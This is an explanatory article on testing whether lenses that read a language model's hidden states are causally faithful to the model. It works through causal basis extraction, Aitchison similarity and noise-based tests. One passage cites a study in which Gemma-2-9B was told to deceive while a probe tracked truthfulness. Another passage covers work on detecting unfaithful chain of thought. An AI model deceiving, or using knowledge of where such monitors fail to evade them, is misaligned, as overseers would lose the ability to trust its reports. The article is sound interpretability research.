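# Testing whether a lens on a language model's hidden states is causally faithful

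## What a lens reads, and why accurate predictions do not show that it is faithful

A lens converts a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes partway through processing a text, into a prediction in the form of a list of words with probabilities. Researchers use lenses to see how a prediction develops, and sometimes to look for conclusions that are present in the hidden states but missing from the model's output.

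Both uses assume that the lens draws on the same information as the model. Such a lens is causally faithful, meaning that when a researcher changes the model's hidden states, the lens's prediction and the model's output change in the same way. A lens can match the model's output on ordinary text without being faithful.

### Layers, the residual stream and the logit lens

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in a text, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) holds a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a memory that all the layers share. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

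$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and one token position, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's update. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The rest comes from a feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each position separately.

At the first layer, the hidden state holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probabilities for the next token. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the hidden state has 1,600 numbers,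 the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and there are 48 layers.

Nothing in this design requires the unembedding matrix to give sensible results anywhere but at the end. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, tried it on GPT-2's intermediate layers anyway, and the results mostly made sense. Partway through the words "an autoregressive", with only "an aut" to go on, the early layers gave "oreceptor" as the top continuation and later ones settled on "oregressive". This is the logit lens:

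$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where "norm" is the model's own final rescaling step. The model's true output is the same expression with all the remaining layers' updates added to $h_\ell$ first, so the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero.

nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the trick works at all. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But these are tendencies. A model could rotate the vector at every layer, compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2, and produce gibberish under the logit lens.

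Some real models come close to that. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly released models, the logit lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read.

### KL divergence and the tuned lens

Improving on the logit lens takes a measure of how far its prediction is from the model's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model distribution $P$ and a lens distribution $Q$ over the vocabulary,

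$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the lens gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A lens that swapped the model's two probabilities would score 0.83 nats, and one that matched the model exactly would score zero. If the model gave 0.5 and 0.5 and the lens gave 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.22 nats instead of 0.19, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

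Belrose and colleagues measured how biased the logit lens can be. They averaged its token probabilities over a dataset and computed the KL divergence between those averages and the final layer's. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 3 nats. The same comparison between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B gave about 0.005 nats.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a correction in front of the unembedding:

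$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates used at layer $\ell$ into those used at the final layer. The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average. Together they form the layer's translator, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Each layer has its own translator, with about 2.56 million adjustable weights for a hidden state of 1,600 numbers.

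Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts only the translator, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}$ means the layers of the model after $\ell$ and the average runs over texts. The target is the model's own output distribution and not the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. Each translator starts as the identity map, which makes it a logit lens at the outset, and then takes 250 training steps on about 262,000 tokens each.

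The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted better on every model tested, including those where the logit lens had failed. For some years, lenses were trained only on models of at most 20 billion parameters because larger ones took too many resources. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues have since fitted 482 lenses to a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model using smaller translators (*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, 2026).

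### How an accurate lens can be unfaithful

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, $u$ and $v$, that are equal on every text run through the model. The later layers use only $u$, giving "yes" a logit of $2u$ and "no" a logit of 0. A lens that uses $2v$ in place of $2u$ will have a KL divergence of zero from the model on every one of these texts. If we then set $v$ to zero and leave $u$ alone, the lens's prediction changes to even odds, while the model's output stays the same.

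Further training on ordinary text would not distinguish this lens from one that reads $u$, because the two have the same loss. A lens can also be faithful but inaccurate. For example, a lens with a logit of $2u + 3$ would have a poor KL score, but its logits would rise and fall exactly when the model's did.

In a real transformer, the most likely source of trouble is information that has not yet reached the hidden state. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a lens on one position's hidden state has no access to what later attention layers will bring in from earlier positions. A trained lens can still lower its loss by predicting that information from anything in the hidden state that correlates with it. Li and Janson's alternative, the OCA lens, replaces the outputs of those later attention layers with constants.

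One of nostalgebraist's examples shows how this could happen. The passage given to GPT-2 used the word "plasma" and later repeated the phrase leading up to it. The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the logit lens showed the word only in the very last layers. A lens trained for a middle layer might predict the word sooner from some general trace of scientific vocabulary. If the model copies the word through attention and does not use that trace, the lens is right for a reason unrelated to the model's computation.

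*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises a related criticism from Gurnee and colleagues. They argue that the tuned lens's objective is correlational, and that on problems with an unspoken intermediate step, the lens tends to show the final answer but not the step. This suggests that the lens is unfaithful but does not prove it. The hidden state might already contain the answer in a form the model uses, or the lens might be computing it from information the model does not use, and the readout looks the same in both cases.

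Two lenses with nearly the same KL score can still make different predictions. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a standard tuned lens and a second lens with the same number of weights arranged differently. Their KL divergences from the model, averaged over the layers, were 0.543 and 0.539, but the two lenses agreed on the top token only 79 percent of the time. The experiment did not test faithfulness, but the paper notes in passing that a translator only has to be accurate on hidden states that the model actually produces. Training does not test how it behaves on a state that someone has altered.

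### The same problem in probes

A tuned lens is a kind of probe, which is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a hidden state. Probes are older than lenses, and researchers learned most of what they know about this kind of failure from studying probes.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could do well only by memorising the labels. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on real parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the random labels. A linear probe did about as well on the real task (97.2 percent) but much worse on the random one (71.2 percent). To avoid this problem, Belrose and colleagues trained their lens on the model's own output, so that learning facts the model lacks would not improve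 the lens's score. This addresses memorised labels, but a lens trained this way can still read $v$ when the model uses $u$.

A probe can find information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover tense from one of these encoders with 82.8 percent accuracy, against 82.9 percent for an encoder trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, observed that early work had largely assumed that models use what probes find.

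One way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) did this and found that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property for its main task. But the method relies on a probe to find the direction to delete. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can give weight to other features even when the concept's own features are enough for 100 percent accuracy. This happens because standard training favours the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, and if a correlated feature separates the few hardest examples, giving it a little weight widens the margin. Deleting the probe's direction then damages features that are not part of the concept.

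More recent work suggests that the effect is large in practice. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe on an image-recognition network to detect a concept such as horses. They then collected pictures without horses that the probe had classified as horses, and used them as the positive examples for training a second probe. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe averaged 74 percent accuracy without being trained on any examples of its concept, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary kind.

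*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most similar to a lens test, because it tracked a probe and the model side by side. The researchers told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive when labeling statements true or false, while the probe predicted from the model's hidden states whether each statement was true. They deleted groups of features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into a small number of active features.

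| Features deleted | Relative shift in the probe's readout | Model's answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| High in the probe's ranking only | 0.24 | 6% |
| High in both the probe's and the model's rankings | 0.05 | 13–27%, depending on how many |
| Random | not compared here | 1% |

The flip rates exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the middle row partly for their estimated effect on the same answer they later measured. Over five repeats, the gap narrowed to 10.5 against 5.9 percent. The top row is better evidence, because those features changed the probe's output a lot and the model's output very little, much as $v$ does in the example above.

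### The test in general form

All of this points to the same kind of experiment for a lens:

1. Run the model on a text up to layer $\ell$ and store the hidden state $h$.
2. Change $h$ to a new state $h'$, for instance by adding noise or removing a direction.
3. Apply the lens to $h$ and to $h'$, and record how its prediction changes.
4. Run the model's remaining layers on $h$ and on $h'$, and record how the output changes.

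After testing many changes on many texts, the researcher compares how the lens's output and the model's output changed. Li and Janson, following Belrose and colleagues, use two scores. Magnitude correlation measures whether the changes that shift the lens's output a lot also shift the model's output a lot. Direction similarity measures whether the two outputs shift towards the same tokens. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean closer agreement.

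The outcome depends on the perturbation family, the rule that supplies the changes in step 2. A rule that always shifts $u$ and $v$ together would give the lens that reads $v$ a perfect result, even though noise that moves them independently would show that the lens is unfaithful.

Researchers also use the word "faithful" about chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can be misleading whether or not a lens on the model is faithful. Some of this research uses lenses. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses one to help detect unfaithful reasoning, which assumes that the lens can be trusted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that logit-lens readings looked the same for faithful and unfaithful reasoning, with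 an average difference of 0.017 logits near the end of the model. This is not evidence against the logit lens, because a faithful lens could give the same result.

Researchers who test lenses disagree mainly about which changes to make. Belrose and colleagues use a search procedure called causal basis extraction to find the directions the lens relies on most, then remove them to check whether the model depends on them too. Another approach adds random noise, scaled so that the model's output changes by a fixed average amount. Gurnee and colleagues, whose Jacobian lens reads a hidden state by its average effect on later outputs, swap one named concept for another inside the model and check whether the output changes accordingly.

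## Testing a lens on the directions it relies on

Belrose and colleagues test a lens by removing the directions it relies on and checking whether the model's output changes too.

A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the amount of that direction in a hidden state $h$. Each number in the hidden state has its own direction, but most directions mix many of those numbers. Like many others in this field, Belrose and colleagues assume that a feature of the text corresponds to one direction.

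Testing directions one at a time can reveal errors that are hard to detect with random noise, which changes all the directions at once. If a lens reads from 50 directions and the model doesn't use one of them, a noise test averages over all 50, so the unused direction hardly lowers the score. Removing the directions one by one would expose it, because removing it would change the lens's output but not the model's.

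Interventions on named concepts can also isolate a single direction, but a researcher has to think of the concept first. A lens might rely on a trace of scientific vocabulary, or on a regularity that nobody has named. A search over directions needs no labels or list of concepts. It also starts with the directions that most affect what the lens shows, where a mismatch would mislead a researcher most.

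Belrose and colleagues look for two properties. First, if removing a direction changes the lens's output a lot, it should also change the model's output a lot. Second, the two outputs should change in the same way, so if the lens doubles its probability for "dog", the model's probability for "dog" should rise too. They call the second property stimulus-response alignment.

### Causal basis extraction

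Amnesic probing, the deletion method described earlier, finds one important direction, while causal basis extraction finds a series of them, ordered by their importance to the lens. Causal basis extraction requires a way to remove a direction and a way to measure how large an effect the removal has.

To remove a direction, Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation:

$$r(h, v) = h + \langle \bar{h} - h,\, v\rangle\, v$$

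where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state over a dataset. Afterwards every hidden state has the same amount of $v$, namely the average amount, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

Setting the amount of $v$ to zero is simpler than setting it to its average, but can give misleading results. Suppose the amount of $v$ is always between 49 and 51, with an average of 50. It carries almost no information about the text, but the lens may depend on it as a constant. Setting it to the average would shift the hidden state by at most 1. Setting it to zero would shift the hidden state by about 50, which could make the prediction much worse and so make $v$ look important.

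The influence of a direction on a lens $f$ is the average KL divergence between the lens's predictions before and after the removal:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\right]$$

This compares the lens with itself, so it doesn't use the correct next token. A direction scores highly only if hidden states vary along it and that variation changes the lens's output. The second condition is the main difference from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variation alone.

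The search then runs as follows:

1. Find the direction $v_1$ with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Find the most influential direction $v_2$ among those at right angles to $v_1$. Without this constraint, the search would return $v_1$ again, or something very close to it.
3. Continue in the same way, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones:

$$v_i = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sigma(v; f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle v, v_j\rangle = 0 \text{ for all } j < i$$

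4. Sort the directions by influence. With a perfect search they would already be in order, but in practice the search sometimes misses the best direction and finds a more influential one later.

Belrose and colleagues measured influence on 131,072 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used a standard gradient-based optimiser (L-BFGS) and started each search from one of the lens's singular vectors, the directions that its matrix stretches the most, because this was faster than starting from random directions. The method still takes a lot of computation because it extracts as many directions at each layer as the hidden state has numbers. A model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state needs 24,576 searches. Li and Janson called the procedure "expensive and unstable" and replaced it with a shortcut.

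The two-number example from the previous section shows what the search does with an unfaithful lens. In that example, the model gives "yes" a logit of $2u$ and the lens gives it $2v$. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are both 1 on half of the texts and both −1 on the other half, so their averages are zero. Removing $v$ alone leaves the model's output unchanged but takes the lens from 88 percent confidence to even odds, which is an influence of 0.33 nats.

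However, the search returns a direction made of 0.38 parts $u$ and 0.92 parts $v$, which captures more of the hidden state than $v$ alone because $u$ and $v$ rise and fall together. On a text where both numbers are 1, removing this direction lowers $v$ to −0.21 and raises the influence on the lens to 0.51 nats. It also cuts $u$ in half, which changes the model's output by 0.07 nats even though the lens reads nothing that the model uses. The gap between 0.51 and 0.07 still shows that the lens is unfaithful, but a test that checked only whether the model's output changed would pass it.

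### Removing the directions from the model

Once they had the directions for a layer, Belrose and colleagues ran the model on a fresh sample of texts up to that layer and stored the hidden states. They then removed one direction $v_i$, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the output had moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\,\|\,\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(r(\mathcal{M}_{\le\ell}(x), v_i))\big)\right]$$

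They removed the direction at every position in the text at once and averaged the divergence over positions. If they had removed it at only one position, later attention layers could have copied the same information from a neighbouring position.

Every direction now has two numbers, its influence on the lens and its influence on the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small openly released model, the Spearman correlation between them was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the directions in the same order. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on each of the model's other layers.

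A spurious direction, like $v$ in the example, would have a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. None was found at layer 18. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because a correlation of 0.89 is possible even if a few directions among a thousand are spurious.

They did find a mild mismatch the other way, in that even the directions that mattered least to the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.0014 nats when removed. Part of this may be because they removed directions at every position. The lens uses only one position, while the model also loses the information its attention layers would have read from the others.

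### Aitchison geometry

Influence measures only the size of a change. If the lens's output moved towards "dog" and the model's output moved equally far towards "cat", the direction would have the same influence on both. To test whether the two outputs change in the same way, Belrose and colleagues needed a method for comparing two changes in probability.

They took it from Aitchison geometry, which the statistician John Aitchison developed for data made up of proportions. It works with ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as the same change as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. To subtract one distribution from another, take the difference of their logarithms and rescale the result to sum to 1:

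$$p \ominus q = \text{softmax}(\log p - \log q)$$

The result is itself a distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are the same, it gives every token equal probability.

The inner product of two distributions, with a weight $w_i$ for each token, is

$$\langle p, q\rangle_w = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{g_w(p)} \log\frac{q_i}{g_w(q)}$$

where $g_w(p)$ is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities in $p$. Dividing by it centres the logarithms, so that their weighted average is zero. Belrose and colleagues take the weights from the model's own output before the intervention. Without weights, the tens of thousands of tokens that the model considers very unlikely would dominate the sum.

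They call the change in the lens's output the stimulus, $S$, and the change in the model's output the response, $R$. The Aitchison similarity between them is

$$\text{sim}(S, R) = \frac{\langle S, R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w}, \qquad \|S\|_w = \sqrt{\langle S, S\rangle_w}$$

This is an ordinary correlation across the vocabulary between the lens's logit changes and the model's, with each token weighted by its original probability in the model. It runs from −1 to 1, and dividing by the lengths makes it independent of the sizes of the two changes.

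Here is an example with three tokens. Some intervention changes the outputs of the lens and the model like this:

| | "dog" | "cat" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens before | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lens after | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Stimulus (after ⊖ before) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stimulus, centred logarithm | 0.347 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Model before (the weights) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Model after | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
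| Response (after ⊖ before) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Response, centred logarithm | 0.239 | −0.349 | 0.750 |

Both outputs move towards "dog" and away from "cat", but they move in opposite directions on "fish". The inner product is found by multiplying together the two centred logarithms and the weight for each token, then adding up the results, which gives 0.0414 + 0.0544 − 0.0130 = 0.0828. The lengths of the stimulus and the response are 0.347 and 0.334, so the similarity is 0.0828 / (0.347 × 0.334), or 0.72.

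With equal weights, the similarity would be only 0.04. The model's probability for "fish" doubled, the largest change in ratio terms, and this would almost cancel the agreement on the two likely tokens. The actual weights prevent this because the model initially gave "fish" only 5 percent.

Weighting tokens only by the model's probabilities can understate large changes in the lens's output. If the lens gives a token a probability of 40 percent and the model gives it 0.1 percent, that token barely counts, even if the lens's probability for it changes a lot.

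### Swapping the top ten directions

For this test, Belrose and colleagues changed ten directions together. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced that part of the hidden state with the same part of a hidden state $h^*$ from a different text, chosen at random:

$$\tilde{h} = h + P(h^* - h)$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only what lies along the ten directions. Replacing that part of the state with the corresponding part from another text is called resampling ablation. The inserted values come from the model itself, so the altered state should be fairly realistic, although the model might never produce that combination of values from the two texts. The swap was made at one token position at a time, and the Aitchison similarities were averaged over positions.

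The model was the even smaller Pythia 160M. Similarity rose towards the later layers for both the tuned lens and the logit lens. This is unsurprising because a late hidden state has fewer layers left to pass through, and even a crude lens is close to the full computation there. The tuned lens scored somewhat higher than the logit lens at every layer.

Each lens was tested on changes along its own top ten directions, which complicates the comparison. The tuned lens may have scored higher because its output follows the model's more closely under the same change, or because agreement is easier along its ten directions. Testing both lenses on both sets of directions would separate these explanations.

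### The OmniLens rerun

In 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated causal basis extraction on GPT-2 Small and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to test whether their own smaller lenses, called OmniLens, were as faithful as a standard tuned lens. An OmniLens translator is the identity map plus a correction that acts on at most 64 directions. On GPT-2 Small, it has about a sixth as many weights as the usual translator.

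For each lens, they extracted 16 directions at each tested layer, measuring influence on 1,024 token positions from Wikipedia text. They then removed each direction from the model, using mean ablation on a separate batch of text. As a control, they did the same with random directions at right angles to one another.

| | GPT-2 Small | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's output, top eight lens directions (nats) | 0.39–0.48 | 0.69–0.81 |
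| Change in the model's output, random directions (nats) | about 0.002–0.007 | about 0.002–0.007 |
| Rank correlation, standard tuned lens | 0.71 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Rank correlation, OmniLens | 0.57–0.61 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Rank correlation, logit lens | 0.40 | 0.52–0.65 |

The ranges in the top row cover all the lenses, and Pettyjohn and colleagues give one range of correlations for all the lenses on the LLaMA model. The directions the lenses relied on changed the model's output about a hundred times as much as random directions did. On this measure, OmniLens did as well as the standard tuned lens.

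The correlations are lower than the 0.89 on Pythia 410M, but the figures are not comparable. Belrose and colleagues ranked a full set of directions, including hundreds that have little effect on either the lens or the model. These are easy to tell apart from the important ones, which raises the correlation. Ordering the top 16 correctly is harder because all of them are important. A correlation over 16 points is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.26 at any one layer when there is no real relationship.

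### Whether the test separates good lenses from poor ones

Every lens in the rerun, even the logit lens, which is the least accurate, easily beat the random directions. This shows that none of the lenses is reading pure noise, but it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

The test may also be too easy to pass. Belrose and colleagues note that transformers often have a few "rogue dimensions" with very high variance, and that removing one can badly damage a model's performance. Any lens that responds to such a direction will tend to rank it highly, because mean ablation moves the hidden state so far along it. The model will also respond strongly, whether or not it uses the direction in the same way as the lens. Ablating a random direction usually moves the hidden state much less, because hidden states vary very little along most directions.

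Research on how sensitive GPT-2 is to changes in its hidden states has found the same problem with random controls. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model responds more to a push towards a hidden state it actually produces than to a push in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes stricter baselines, such as the difference between two real hidden states from unrelated texts. Such a difference follows the natural variation of the hidden states but does not depend on any lens. The result would be much more convincing if lens directions still changed the model's output far more than these baselines did.

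Even then, a high score against the control would not prove that a lens is faithful. The lens that reads $v$ in the two-number example would probably pass, because changing the hidden state along the direction it relies on most also changes $u$. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with probes, where deleting the probe's direction also damaged other features.

The rank correlation is a better test of this because it measures whether the directions that matter most to the lens also matter most to the model. It separated the lenses on GPT-2 Small and ranked them in the order most researchers would expect, but it did not separate them at all on the LLaMA model.

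One possible reason is that the logit lens really is about as faithful as the others on that model. Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that the lenses differ in the layer at which they settle on their final top token. On the LLaMA model, OmniLens settled within one layer of the standard tuned lens on 31 to 38 percent of examples, and the logit lens did so on 25 percent. But this measures agreement between lenses, and two lenses can disagree while being equally faithful to the model.

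The flat result could also be an artefact of the measurement. The LLaMA model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the search used only 1,024 positions. With so few positions, a search can find directions whose influence is partly due to chance in the sample, so their order may change on new text. This problem would be smaller for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 numbers. Pettyjohn and colleagues add that the order of influence is among the last properties of a lens to settle during training, and among the most sensitive to the random seed. A rerun with the 131,072 tokens that Belrose and colleagues used would help decide between these explanations.

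Another weakness of rank correlation is that it ignores the size of the influences. A lens ten times as sensitive as the model to every direction would still score a perfect 1. The scatter plot that Belrose and colleagues made of the two influences would show this, but a table of correlations does not.

Some evidence suggests that a test of this general kind can tell two trained lenses apart. When Li and Janson removed directions that they had found with their shortcut, the OCA lens beat the tuned lens at every layer on both magnitude correlation and direction similarity. The evidence doesn't yet include a lens deliberately built to be unfaithful, for example by training it on texts where a harmless feature always accompanies the one the model uses. If such a lens failed the test, high scores for other lenses would be stronger evidence that they are faithful.

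### Directions that the lens ignores

The main objection to this approach is that it tests only the directions the lens relies on. Suppose the model gives "yes" a logit of $2u + 2t$, and a lens gives it $2u$. The search finds $u$, removing $u$ changes the lens and the model in much the same way, and the lens passes. But if $t$ changes, the model's output will change while the lens's output stays the same.

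One reply is that causal basis extraction, run in full, finds as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, including those that matter little to the lens. Together these directions span the whole space, including $t$. A direction that the model used and the lens ignored would appear in the results with a small influence on the lens and a large one on the model.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because once the search has used up the directions that affect the lens, it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. It will probably return hundreds of directions that each contain a little of $t$, rather than $t$ itself. If $t$ were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, removing any one of them would have about a thousandth of the effect on the model that removing $t$ would have. The 0.0014-nat minimum on Pythia 410M does not rule out such a case. The reply does not apply to the OmniLens rerun,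 which stopped after 16 directions.

A better reply is to combine the test with ordinary accuracy. If $t$ varies from text to text and the model uses it, a lens that ignores $t$ will make worse predictions, which will increase its KL divergence from the model. The lens can avoid this increase only by relying on another direction that correlates with $t$, and causal basis extraction is designed to find the directions a lens relies on. So a lens that scores well on both accuracy and this test is unlikely to leave out anything that regularly affects the model's output.

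The word "regularly" matters because a lens can ignore $t$ and lose almost no accuracy if $t$ is nearly constant on ordinary text and changes only in rare situations. Mean ablation would not reveal $t$ either, because the amount of $t$ in each hidden state is already close to the average.

For directions that do vary, researchers could run the search on the model instead of the lens. The definition of influence works for any function from hidden states to predictions, so $f$ could be the model's own remaining layers. The search would then return the directions that most influence the model's predictions, and researchers could remove them and check whether the lens's predictions changed. This would directly test whether the lens misses directions the model uses, but every step of the search would have to run the remaining layers instead of a single matrix, and Belrose and colleagues already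 considered the search on the lens computationally demanding.

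## Testing a lens with noise set to a fixed change in the output

Li and Janson test a lens by adding random noise to the hidden state, scaled so that the model's output changes by a fixed amount on average. They then check whether the lens's prediction changes when the model's output does, and whether it shifts towards the same tokens.

Noise avoids two problems with searching for the directions a lens relies on. Each draw of noise contains a little of every direction in which the hidden states vary, including any that the lens ignores. The noise also doesn't depend on the lens, so a researcher can apply the same changes to two lenses. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens and the logit lens on different directions, which made it hard to tell why the tuned lens scored higher.

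The method is also easy to run, since it needs no search and no list of concepts. Its main drawback is that a low score doesn't identify the direction that caused it.

### The OCA lens

Li and Janson used the test to compare the tuned lens with a lens of their own, the OCA lens (short for "optimal constant attention"). It reads the hidden state at the last token position, where the model predicts the next token. The logit lens skips all the remaining layers, but the OCA lens skips only their attention and keeps their MLPs. For each layer $k$ after $\ell$, it computes

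$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + \text{MLP}_k(h_{k-1} + a_k)$$

where the constant vector $a_k$ takes the place of that layer's attention output. After the last layer, the lens applies the model's own final rescaling and unembedding matrix.

The constants are the same for every text, so they can't add information from earlier positions. With the model frozen, training adjusts all the constants together to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's output.

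A lens that uses the average attention output at each layer would be simpler, but the best constants can't do worse, because training could choose the averages. On a task where GPT-2 Small had to identify which of two people received something, Li and Janson replaced attention heads and MLPs one at a time. For the median component, the best constant did about a third as much damage to the output as the average did. Part of the reason is that using an average can give the later layers misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, as well as remove information.

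The OCA lens has far fewer trained parameters than the tuned lens. In GPT-2-XL, the 48-layer model used for the comparison, an OCA lens placed after layer 10 has 38 constants of 1,600 numbers each, or 60,800 parameters in total. A tuned lens at the same layer has about 42 times as many.

It also predicts the model's output better. Its KL divergence from the model falls below 0.01 nats at around layer 35, while the tuned lens doesn't get that low even at the last layer. The tuned lens's result is a little odd, because if "the last layer" means the hidden state after all 48 layers, a tuned lens could reach zero divergence there by leaving the state unchanged. In that case, some of the gap would come from how Li and Janson trained their tuned lens and not from its design. They report training both lenses for a similar time, about three to five hours on one GPU.

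The OCA lens does a lot of computation of its own, so its output is better understood as what the model could predict at this position if attention brought in no more information. Suppose the hidden state after layer 10 represents the Eiffel Tower, and an MLP at layer 30 looks up the city. The OCA lens would show "Paris" at layer 10, although nothing in the hidden state represents Paris yet.

That can still help find conclusions missing from the model's output. Li and Janson gave GPT-2-XL text classification tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt, some of them with deliberately wrong answers. They measured how much more accurate each lens was, at its best layer, than the model's output. With wrong examples in the prompt, the gain in sorting Wikipedia articles by topic was 28.8 percentage points for the OCA lens and 19.2 for the tuned lens. The OCA lens had the larger gain on 11 of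 the 15 datasets with wrong examples and on 12 with correct ones.

### Why the output sets the scale

The same amount of noise added to a hidden state might barely affect the output at one layer and ruin it at another, because layers differ both in the magnitude of their hidden states and in how strongly the output depends on them. If the noise is too weak, there is almost no change to compare, and if it is too strong, the test measures how the model behaves on hidden states unlike any it normally produces.

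One solution is to scale the noise to the natural variation of the numbers being changed. Causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores facts, adds noise to the numbers representing the tokens that name a sentence's subject. The noise has three times the usual standard deviation of those numbers. When Li and Janson ran causal tracing on GPT-2-XL, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6 to 12.3 percent. But the noise level was not chosen to produce a fall of that size, and three standard deviations could have a much larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

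For their lens test, Li and Janson instead fixed the size of the effect on the output, setting the noise at each layer so that the KL divergence between the model's original and altered outputs averaged about 0.2 nats. In the earlier two-token example, changing the probabilities from 80 and 20 percent to 50 percent each gave a similar divergence of 0.19 nats.

### The procedure

For a lens at layer $\ell$, the test with random noise runs as follows:

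1. Run the model on many texts up to layer $\ell$. Store the hidden state $h$ at the last position of each text, and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these states, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
2. Draw a random vector $Z$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Divide it by its length to get a direction, $V = Z/\|Z\|$.
3. Draw a single number $Z'$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of $Z$.
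4. Add the noise to the hidden state:

$$\xi(h) = h + c\,Z'\,V$$

5. Choose the constant $c$ so that, averaged over texts and draws of noise,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(h)\,\|\,\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(\xi(h))\big)\right] \approx 0.2$$

6. With $c$ fixed, apply the lens to $h$ and to $\xi(h)$, and run the model's remaining layers on both.
7. Compute the magnitude correlation and the direction similarity.

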